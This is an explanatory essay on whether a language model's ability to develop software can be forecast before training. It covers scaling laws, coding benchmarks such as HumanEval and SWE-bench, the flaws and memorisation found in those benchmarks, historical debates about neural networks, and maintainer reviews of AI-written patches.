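# Can a neural network's ability to develop software be predicted before it is trained?

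## Predicting an ability before training and observing it afterwards

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol). Some language models now write working programs and fix faults in software that people rely on. Engineers did not program this ability line by line. How much of it could the builders have predicted before training, and how much could they learn only by testing the finished network?

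### What designers choose and what training fills in

The designers choose an architecture, which is the arrangement of the calculations. Most language models use the transformer, a stack of similar layers that combine information from different places in the text. The designers also choose the number of layers and their width. They collect the training data and set the objective, which in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, is to predict the next token. They also decide how much training compute to use, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations in training.

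A network's parameters start out as random numbers. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error in the network's predictions, and the training program then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. Over billions or trillions of tokens, the network becomes good at predicting text. Nobody enters facts or skills by hand. In an explainer, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed".

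A network's architecture is a surprisingly poor guide even to how well it predicts text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared transformers of different shapes. A standard transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, excluding the tables that encode its vocabulary, so a network with 6 layers of width 4,288 has about 1.3 billion and one with 48 layers of width 1,600 has about 1.5 billion. The 6-layer network came within 3% of the 48-layer one on loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss depended mostly on size, data and compute, none of which is specific to software. The
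training objective isn't specific to software either, because it treats a Python file as more text to predict.

Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a network's architecture, objective, size and training data often don't settle which abilities it will have. "It only predicts the next word, so it cannot really program" is an example of what they call the Redescription Fallacy, which is to rule out a higher-level ability from a low-level description of a system without showing that no system of that description could have it. The opposite inference, that a network will program because its training data contain code, also needs further support. Nobody had trained OpenAI's GPT-3 specifically to write programs, and people learned that it could write simple ones by trying it. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, quoted in Computer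 Weekly, still calls the arrival of new capabilities "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

### Three statements that need different evidence

Before a network is trained, there is nothing to test, so a prediction that it will be able to develop software needs other evidence. This could be results from smaller networks of the same design, along with a rule for extrapolating them to the larger size and a record of how accurate earlier predictions made with that rule were, counting only those made in advance. A well-tested theory of when abilities appear would also work.

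It is much easier to show that a trained network appears to develop software than to predict this before training. The network only has to be given a task and write a program that passes some tests. One demonstration is enough, although a score over many tasks is more useful because it measures how often the network succeeds.

"It does develop software" asks for more than a score. The tests have to accept correct programs and reject faulty ones, the network must not have met the answers during training, and the tasks have to resemble the work that people mean by software development. A network that has memorised a published solution looks better than it is. It can also look worse than it is. CSET points out that evaluations can generally show the presence of a capability and not its absence, because a better prompt or better tools may bring out what the first attempt missed. (Researchers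 call this bringing-out elicitation.)

Nearly every forecast made before training predicts a test score, which reflects how capable the network will appear. If the test is flawed, even a perfect forecast of the score can be misleading about the network's actual ability.

### From one function to a large repository

Software development ranges from a programmer writing a function of a few lines from a clear description to a team maintaining hundreds of thousands of lines of code for years while users report faults and ask for changes. Whether a network "can develop software" has no definite answer until someone specifies the kind of work.

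HumanEval consists of relatively short programming tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote its 164 Python problems by hand because GitHub, the code-hosting site that supplied their training data, already holds solutions to many published exercises. Each problem gives a function's name, its inputs and a description in English, and comes with 7.7 tests on average. One problem is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. Another is to sum the odd numbers in even positions. A third provides code that scrambles a string by rotating its characters in groups of three, and the task is to write the function that unscrambles it. Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, had a 0.9 probability of passing the first problem's tests on a single attempt, 0.17 for the second and 0.005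 for the third.

Those are probabilities because a language model picks its tokens partly at random, and the same model can pass a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The pass rate is the probability that one sampled program passes the tests. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs does. To estimate it for a problem, Chen and colleagues drew n samples, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

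$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and then averaged over the problems. The fraction is the chance that k samples, drawn from the n without replacement, all come from the failures. With 10 samples of which 2 pass, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20, and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The obvious shortcut of plugging the observed 0.20 into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 0.67, and this method comes out too low on average. The choice of k matters enormously. Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred, so a forecast of "the HumanEval score" that leaves out k could miss by forty points without anybody being wrong about the model.

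*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can resolve real issues reported in software projects. Its 2,294 tasks were selected from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each task comes from an accepted pull request that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and a codebase that averages 438,000 lines, and it has to find the few places that need editing. The human fixes averaged 33 lines across 1.7 files. The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

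Flaws in the benchmark caused some of that failure. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task in which the hidden test required the exact wording of a warning message that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one, and discarded 68.3%. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. An edit succeeds only if the tests for the reported fault now pass and the tests for the rest of the code still pass. The model cannot see either set of tests. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, resolved 33.2% of the 500 tasks.

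Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small repairs to real software. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that annotators estimated how long each task would take an experienced engineer who knows the code. The estimate was under fifteen minutes for 39% of the tasks, fifteen minutes to an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three of the 500. Fixes in the quickest group changed five lines on average. Nearly half the tasks come from the web framework Django. A model's score also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets it search files, edit them and run commands. Brand and Denain give 23% for GPT-4o with one scaffold and 33.2% with another.

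By February 2026 the top score had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that a strong model, o3, had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the full set, well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated the year before. Second, every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. Scores can therefore understate a model's ability to develop software because of flawed tasks, or overstate it because the model has already seen the answers. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding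 evaluations*, also from OpenAI, describes the audit behind that decision, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Much software work falls outside all of these. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends issue-fixing to seven other widely used languages, lists some tasks that issue-fixing leaves out: generating whole projects, setting up the environment code runs in, reproducing bugs, and testing and maintenance. In May 2026 the SWE-bench team released ProgramBench, which tests whether models can write substantial software from scratch.

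### The quantity that designers can forecast best

Loss is the easiest thing to predict about a network before it is trained. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

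A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or a score, to model size, data or compute. The usual form for compute is

$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

where C is the training compute and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to the losses of smaller models. The constant c is a floor: text is partly unpredictable, and more compute does not help with that part. The rest, aC^(−b), is the reducible loss. With b = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. A thousand times the compute cuts it by 29%. To halve it takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million. These are poor returns, but steady ones, and steadiness is what a forecaster wants. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.050 across eight orders of magnitude of compute, using a version of the formula with no floor. Code behaves in much the same way.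 *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports the loss of 117 models on code, and it falls smoothly as either the model or the data grows.

Nobody has derived these constants from first principles, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope differs between regimes. The fit also depends on choices that look minor. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the same training runs give b = 0.044 without a floor and b = 0.065 with a floor of 0.99. If both curves start from a hypothetical loss of 3.0, they predict 2.21 and 2.27 after a thousandfold increase in compute, which is close enough for most purposes. After a millionfold increase they predict 1.63 and 1.81, so the choice of fit matters more in longer forecasts.

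Researchers also need to tune small models' training settings carefully to find a scaling law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied how many combinations of settings, such as learning rate, they tried at each model size, and kept the best combination. They could not recover a usable law with 4 or 16 combinations per size, but they got an accurate one with 256.

The formula predicts a network's loss, but a user wants to know whether the network will fix a bug, which the formula does not predict. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work which found that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, provided the pre-training data stay the same. They add that those capabilities may be hard to know in advance. The finding helps someone who already has a model at a given loss and wants to know about another model with the same loss. It helps much less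 with a loss that no model has yet reached, which is the usual situation for the builders of the largest networks.

### What counts as a prediction

The word "predicted" covers practices of very different strength. A registered prediction is one written down before anyone could know the result. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its pass rate on part of HumanEval using models trained with at most a thousandth. Neither forecast is known to have preceded training. OpenAI made the loss forecast shortly after the run started, without using partial results, and registered the HumanEval forecasts before the run finished. More importantly, GPT-4's design was already settled and the results were not yet available.

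A back-test uses results that already exist but keeps them out of the fit. Lourie and colleagues fitted their laws on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million for validation, and kept a 268-million-parameter model for the final test. Back-tests are inexpensive and anyone can repeat them. Their weakness is that the results are already available, so an analyst can try five formulas and keep only the one that works, without intending to mislead. Back-tests also tend to extrapolate less far than predictions made before training. In Lourie and colleagues' test, the final model was about eight times the size of the largest one in the fit.

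Fitting a curve to results that are already known doesn't test whether the curve could have predicted them. The curve may still describe the results well and suggest a formula worth registering before the next model is trained. CSET raises this point about the dispute over "emergent" abilities, in which researchers devised the measures that made sudden gains look gradual only after they had seen the gains.

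A confident prediction must be specific enough that it could turn out wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) frames prediction as a mapping from input features to an indicator of performance or safety. In its example of training a large language model, the inputs are compute, number of tokens and number of parameters, and the indicator is the score on some task. A forecast about software needs more detail. It should name the model, including its data and any post-training (later training that turns the raw model into an assistant or agent), and the measure, including its version, the value of k in pass@k and the scaffold. It also needs a date and a probability or an interval, such as "between 60% and 70% on HumanEval at pass@1, with 90% probability".

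A single result that falls within its predicted 90% interval is weak evidence that the method's intervals really have a 90% chance of containing the result, since this would happen half the time even if the true chance were 50%. Ten such results in a row are stronger evidence. That would happen about 35% of the time if the true chance were 90%, but only about once in a thousand times if it were 50%.

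Even if a forecast of a network's average performance is correct, we cannot predict from it which tasks the network will complete. When Jimenez and colleagues gave models the files that needed editing, Claude 2 and a smaller specialised model resolved similar numbers of issues (110 and 91), but Claude 2 resolved only 42% of the issues that the smaller model resolved.

Forecasting a training run is also different from forecasting an industry. CSET separates the economic question of what scale companies will train at next year from the scientific question of what a model of known scale will be able to do. Someone who predicts that the best score on a benchmark will pass 80% by a certain date has to guess at budgets, chips, new training methods and better scaffolds. They can be right without knowing anything about a particular network, because it doesn't matter which company reaches that score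 or how. Predicting the score of one fully specified run requires none of those guesses, and the prediction may be right even if nobody ever pays to train the network.

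## Programming ability discovered after training

Long before any neural network could write a program, people argued about what the builders of a network could know in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote several essays in 2007 and 2008 about bad reasons for expecting a machine to become intelligent. A popular one at the time was that neural networks resemble the brain.

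### Likeness to the brain as a ground for prediction

Yudkowsky's *Artificial Addition* (2007) is a parable about a world where people can add but don't know how they do it. Their calculators use a table of sums that experts typed in by hand, and give an error for "two hundred plus two hundred". To build something better, one person wants a machine that learns arithmetic facts by reading the Web, another wants to wait for computers as powerful as the brain, predicted for 2031, and a third wants to train a neural network to do arithmetic without understanding how it works. Nobody tries to find out what addition is, and Yudkowsky thought AI researchers were making the same mistake about intelligence. In another 2007 essay, he complained that outsiders still presented neural networks as a revolutionary new idea in AI, though the idea was three decades old.

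*Failure By Analogy* (2008) gives the argument more directly. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A neural network resembles a human brain in some respects. Both consist of many simple connected units working in parallel.
2. Human brains are intelligent.
3. Two things that share some properties need not share any others. Earthworms have neurons too.
4. The inference from brain to network would work if the shared properties were the ones that produce intelligence. The people making the inference could not show this, and could not explain how their network would produce intelligence without pointing at the brain.

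The likeness therefore does not justify claiming that the network will be intelligent. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a computer chip, whose designer can prove, without mentioning an abacus, that it will add correctly.

The essay also suggests judging a prediction by how shocked you would have a right to be if it failed. Astronomers who used general relativity to predict Mercury's position next July could be very shocked if the planet turned up in the orbit of Mars, whereas someone who predicted that house prices would rise next year because they had risen for twenty years would have no such right if prices fell. The scaling laws for loss fall between these cases because their record is much stronger than twenty years of house prices, but they have no theory behind them comparable to general relativity.

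Premise 3 is logically correct, but it sets a demanding standard for evidence. The economist Robin Hanson objected at the time that similar things are often similar because they have similar causes, and that a likeness one person considers superficial may look structural to another. A forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec is also awkward for the premise. In *Mind Children* (1988), he compared the brain's computing power with the growth of computers and expected machines equivalent to humans in about forty years, or around 2028. That date looks much more plausible now than it did in 2008. But the forecast gave only a single date for a very broad ability, and it would not have helped anyone predict which network would write working software.

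### Did the argument dismiss neural networks?

Once large language models worked, readers went back to these essays and disagreed about what Yudkowsky had actually claimed.

On the unfavourable reading, Yudkowsky predicted that neural networks would fail, and he was wrong. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), a blog post by an admirer of the parable, concedes that the parable aged badly. The plans it ridicules include learning from natural language on the Web and training a network that its makers don't understand, and together these fairly describe how companies later built language models. One sentence in *Artificial Addition* is also hard to read as a narrow point about analogies: "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." Another of the 2008 essays compares expecting a neural network to think with building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it will walk.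 Yudkowsky also wrote "I'm no fan of neurons" in a comment from the period.

On the favourable reading, Yudkowsky criticised a bad reason for believing a prediction and left open whether the prediction was true. When an imagined enthusiast in one of the 2008 essays said that neural networks solve problems and nobody knows how, Yudkowsky answered that not knowing is bad, but he didn't deny that they solve problems. He also wrote that thirty years without success did not, on their own, justify any conclusion. A reply to *The world where LLMs are possible* defends the parable similarly, saying that it was about lines of research that leave people as confused as before, and that a language model's ability to do sums doesn't explain what arithmetic is.

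Yudkowsky's later statements support the critics about what he expected. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought stacking transformer layers would go, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. In *More Was Possible*, a review of a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Clara Collier says that he was highly sceptical of neural networks for years and credits him with admitting the mistake.

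The essays draw two conclusions, and only the second failed. The first is that a network's likeness to the brain is no reason to be confident it will work, which follows from the four premises above. The second is that a network nobody understands will not work, which also requires the premise that a builder without the key insight is searching blindly for a tiny target. Training turned out to be very different from a blind search, because every adjustment is chosen to reduce the network's error. The training procedure therefore does much of the searching that Yudkowsky expected human understanding to do.

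The history of flight, which both sides cite, shows why building something should be distinguished from predicting how well it will work. *Failure By Analogy* says the Wright brothers calculated, without reference to birds, that their plane would fly. A critic replied that the brothers had copied their method of steering, twisting the wings, from birds, and that they relied on wind-tunnel tests much more than on theory. Another pointed out that the Montgolfier brothers thought smoke lifted their balloon. The balloon still flew, so people can build something that works without understanding why. The wind tunnel is more relevant to forecasting, because it let the Wrights choose a wing by testing small models before they built the full-sized one. Researchers do much the same when they fit scaling laws to small networks.

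The argument in 2008 was about "intelligence", not software. Even a reader who sided with neural networks would not have learned from it that they would write Python, how large they would have to be to do so, or how well they would write it.

### GPT-3 and Codex

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on web pages, books and Wikipedia. Its staff then found by experimenting that the model could write simple Python programs from docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers put at the top of a function. Chen and colleagues describe this unplanned ability as rudimentary, but it led them to hypothesize that a GPT model trained further on the huge amount of public code on GitHub would program much better. They collected Python files from 54 million public repositories, filtered them down to 159 gigabytes, and used them to train Codex.

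The results on HumanEval, with one sample per problem, included these:

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 billion | general text | 0% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | mixed text, about 8% of it code from GitHub | 11.4% |
| Codex | 12 million | Python from GitHub | 2.0% |
| Codex | 300 million | Python from GitHub | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | general text, then Python from GitHub | 28.8% |
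| Codex-S | 12 billion | as Codex, then correct standalone functions | 37.7% |

The clearest comparison is between the 12-billion-parameter versions of GPT and Codex, which have the same architecture. GPT solves none of the problems, while Codex, which received extra training almost entirely on code, solves more than a quarter of them. Even the smallest Codex, with a thousandth of the parameters, does better than GPT. A prediction based only on architecture and size would have given both large models the same score.

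GPT-J, which the open research group EleutherAI trained on a public collection of text called the Pile, is better at programming than a GPT model twice its size. The 8% of the Pile that is code probably explains most of this, but the two models also differ in the rest of their data and in how they were trained. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-J performed about as well as a Codex model with 300 million parameters, so a small model trained on a dataset made of code can match a general model twenty times its size that was trained on a modest share of code.

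From that, a designer can tell which changes should raise the score, but not by how much, and the developers of Codex misjudged at least one part of its training. They expected that starting from a GPT model would help, because the problems are written in English and GPT already handled English well. Training did converge faster, but to their surprise, the finished model was no better than one that had started from random parameters.

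GPT's score of zero on HumanEval is compatible with a weak ability to write code, because the test only counts whole working functions. This line of work began when people noticed that a GPT model could write simple programs. That model was probably much larger than 12 billion parameters, and the programs may have been easier than HumanEval's problems. Testing only one attempt per problem can also understate what a stronger model can do. Codex-S scores 37.7% with one sample per problem and 77.5% when any of 100 samples may pass.

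Chen and colleagues also trained Codex at a range of sizes, and this is where the story becomes less mysterious. The loss on held-out code followed a power law,

$$L(N) \propto \left(\frac{N}{5.92 \times 10^{7}}\right)^{-0.13}$$

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those in the vocabulary tables. Ten times the parameters cut the loss by about 26%. The pass rates rose smoothly too, along what looked like part of an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of size.

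Even a crude extrapolation from the smaller models' published scores predicts the largest model's score fairly well. The 300-million-parameter model solves 13.2% of the problems and the 2.5-billion-parameter model solves 21.4%. A straight line through those two points, with size on a logarithmic scale, reaches 27.4% at 12 billion parameters, where the measured score is 28.8%. A line through the 12-million and 85-million models (2.0% and 8.2%) has to be extended much further and reaches 24%. Because these predictions are made in hindsight, they are much weaker evidence than a registered forecast such as OpenAI's for GPT-4.

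The extrapolation also only works within the Codex family. A line fitted to GPT models that all score near zero would have predicted another score near zero, so it could not have predicted what happened when OpenAI changed the training data. OpenAI trained the small Codex models needed to fit a useful line only after its staff had discovered that a GPT model could program and decided to build on that ability.

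### What heads of laboratories say they cannot foresee

Leaders of the leading AI companies have said they can't list a model's abilities in advance. In November 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Financial Times that until the company trained GPT-5, predicting what it would do was "a fun guessing game". He said OpenAI was trying to get better at predicting capabilities because doing so matters for safety, but he could not say exactly what GPT-5 would do that GPT-4 had not.

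Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. In an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei recalled that the loss was remarkably predictable but that particular abilities were not, such as when models learn arithmetic or learn to code. Amodei compared this to the weather, where averages are much easier to predict than a particular day. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compared training a model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that results. That remark is more about the mechanisms inside a network than its test scores, but developers who can't predict the mechanisms have one less way to predict the abilities.

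Altman and Amodei see results that nobody outside their companies sees, including failed runs and internal forecasts. But they have products to sell, and claims about a model's unknown abilities are good publicity. They also have a commercial reason to be vague, because a precise forecast of the next model would help competitors. Their testimony is somewhat more credible because they run rival companies but describe the same pattern, and because Amodei's account of smooth loss agrees with published work.

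Altman's remark is broadly consistent with the GPT-4 report, even though that report, which OpenAI had published eight months earlier, described a successful forecast of a coding score. The forecast concerned a test that OpenAI had already chosen. The question "What will GPT-5 do that GPT-4 can't?" doesn't specify a test, so someone would first have to think of the abilities worth measuring. A company could forecast fifty benchmark scores accurately and still be surprised by an ability that none of them covers.

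### Claude Mythos Preview

A more recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable programmer than Codex. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026 because of its ability to break into software. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) says that the company did not explicitly train the model to do this, and attributes the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

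Mythos Preview was much better than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to make it do what an attacker wants. Anthropic had asked Opus 4.6 to write working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

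This only partly resembles the case of GPT-3, in which an ability that nobody had trained for also appeared in the finished model. Writing an exploit is a difficult kind of programming that requires reading unfamiliar code, working out precisely how it behaves and writing something that depends on the details. Anyone who expected the next model to be a better programmer therefore had a decent reason to expect it to be a better attacker. In March 2026, while writing about its work with Firefox's developer Mozilla, Anthropic warned that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last long. The warning was hardly a forecast, however, because it gave no numbers and Anthropic may well have already seen some results from the model it announced in April.

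*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On this estimate, extending the trend would have predicted these exploitation skills, but about seven months too late. That is a serious error for a company deciding whether to release a model now or a bank deciding when to patch its systems. It is much smaller than failing to imagine the ability at all, which is roughly where everyone stood with GPT-3 and Python. Developers who say "We did not train it to do this" may still have been able to predict the ability.

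### When nobody predicted it

Each of these cases shows that people failed to predict an ability, or at least its timing. Showing that nobody could have predicted it would require a serious attempt that failed despite using the best data and methods available before training, and preferably repeated failures by several people. No such attempt seems to be on record for GPT-3's programming, so the lack of a prediction mostly shows that nobody tried to make one. HumanEval did not exist, so there was no score to forecast, and OpenAI had not trained a series of small models on code whose results could be extrapolated.

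The cases that people remember are also a biased sample. An unexpected ability to write programs makes a good story, so a model's developers put it in the introduction of a paper, while an expected improvement of about four points in Python gets only a row in a table. The number of famous surprises is therefore weak evidence of how often models' abilities surprise their developers. Measuring that would require a list of abilities chosen before training, with a forecast recorded for each, including the forecasts that came true.

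## What tests of a trained network show about software development

Forecasts of a network's ability to develop software are nearly always checked against test scores. A good score is evidence of that ability only if the network had not memorized the answers, the tests distinguished good code from bad, the people who maintain the software would accept the result, and success carries over to other work. Each of these conditions has failed in at least one documented case.

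Current models can still develop software in the ordinary sense of the words. In an experiment at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The result boots on a laptop and has its own drivers, permanent file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, also reports that the model scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark for coding agents, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. It is less clear how well a particular score measures the ability to develop software, and therefore how much a forecast of the score tells us about that ability.

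### Answers the network has already seen

SWE-bench takes its tasks from public repositories, which many companies also use as training data. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it searched for memorised answers. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, original human fix and tests, and 15 turns to prompt three other models for details of the task. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply revealed. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the corrected pattern for checking usernames in Django. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another project's code word for word.

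A model that can reproduce a fix from memory may still have solved the task without relying on that memory. Tasks that nobody could reasonably solve from the description alone give better evidence of memorisation, because a model that hasn't memorised the answer should fail them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

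Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which is about the size of the gain in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, so memory doesn't necessarily explain the gain, but the gain is not reliable evidence of six points of extra skill. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw during training. It did not estimate how many points this exposure adds, which a forecaster would need to know. If a company trains its large model on new data that its small models did not see, the large model's score can jump for a reason that a curve fitted to the small models leaves out.

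### Faulty tests

Among the 138 tasks that engineers reviewed in the same audit, 35.5% had tests that were too narrow, meaning that they required a detail of the original fix. One such task comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name crashes before the tests begin. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the model is given a description of only one, so it fails if it fixes only that issue.

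These faults make models look worse than they are. Tests can also pass bad code, because they only check behaviour that someone thought to test. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of SWE-bench projects to review AI-written patches that had passed the tests. The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not resolve the reported issue or had bugs.

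The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI found serious flaws in a much larger share of the tasks it audited (59.4%), partly because it audited tasks that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. As models improve, they solve more of the sound tasks, so broken ones make up a growing share of their failures. METR pooled patches from several models, including weaker ones that still failed many sound tasks. Even on a flawed task, a failed patch may be wrong. The sample is also small, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

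A benchmark can therefore be adequate for weak models and poor for strong ones. This is a problem for forecasts, which usually use results from weak models to predict how a strong one will perform.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

Software projects hold new code to a higher standard than passing the tests. To measure the difference, METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and decided whether they would merge each one. All but 31 of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which patches came from humans.

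The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had originally merged all of them. To allow for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted merge rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. With that average gap, a model that scores 60% on the tests would have an adjusted merge rate of about 36% and a raw rate of about 24%.

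Some rejected patches broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons changed from model to model, so progress can look very different depending on the measure. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95. The share that maintainers would also merge hardly changed, because many of the patches that newly passed fell short on quality.

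METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks their projects normally run. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

If the gap between test scores and merge rates were constant, a forecaster could predict the merge rate by predicting the test score and subtracting 24 points. It isn't clear from METR's data whether the gap is constant. Merge rates seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could be growing, shrinking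 or staying the same.

### Other kinds of coding work

Many research groups train existing models further on records of agents fixing SWE-bench-style issues, which raises the models' benchmark scores a lot. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models also improved at other coding work.

They built three tests from one version of Django, which supplies nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the extra training had taught general skills, they should have been easiest to see there. The tests use 359 methods, which are functions attached to a class of objects:

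- In the generation test, the model receives a description of a method and writes it.
- In the completion test, it receives the first half of a method, without the description, and writes the rest.
- In the repair test, it receives a file with one broken method and the resulting error messages, and has to find the method and correct it.

Django's own tests decide whether the answer is right. The study also used recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming exercises. These are some of the results, in percent:

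| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| Skywork-SWE, tuned from it | 38.0 | 68.8 | 57.7 | 41.8 | 27.3 |
| OpenHands LM 32B, tuned from it | 37.2 | 66.6 | 48.8 | 13.9 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 67.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 61.0 |
| DeepSWE-Preview, tuned from it | 42.2 | 67.7 | 44.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 |

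Tuning raised the SWE-bench scores of the study's seven tuned models by 13 to 33 points. On the other four tests, the tuned models did worse than the originals in 18 of 28 comparisons and better in 10. All ten gains were under five points, and six of them were on generation. Each model had one attempt per method, and a score near 65% on 359 methods has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Small changes in either direction could therefore be noise, but some of the losses are far too large for that.

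Shibaev and colleagues then tuned two Qwen models on one of the three Django tasks at a time. The tuned model improved at the task it was trained on in all six cases, but got worse in 13 of 18 comparisons on other tasks. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on completion raised its completion score from 60.2% to 74.7% and lowered its repair score from 47.4% to 24.5%.

Some of these losses have little to do with programming ability. The generation score of SWE-agent-LM-7B, another of the SWE-bench-tuned models, fell from 52.9% to 5.9%, largely because the model wrapped its code in the tags it had learned to use as an agent, which the grading program couldn't read. Across the seven tuned models, about 47% of the answers that went from right to wrong had formatting errors like this, while the other 53% had more substantial mistakes in the code.

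Two models in the table that had not been tuned for SWE-bench in this way rank differently on the two tests. Qwen3-32B beats Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench Verified by 23.0% to 7.0%, but loses to it on completion by 43.5% to 60.2%. Shibaev and colleagues call this suggestive, which seems right for one pair of models. Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5-Coder, which specialises in code, memorised more of Django, since this version has been public since 2022. That would help most with completing a half-written method. The study kept the Django methods it used for training separate from those it used for testing, but the models may have already seen both in pre-training.

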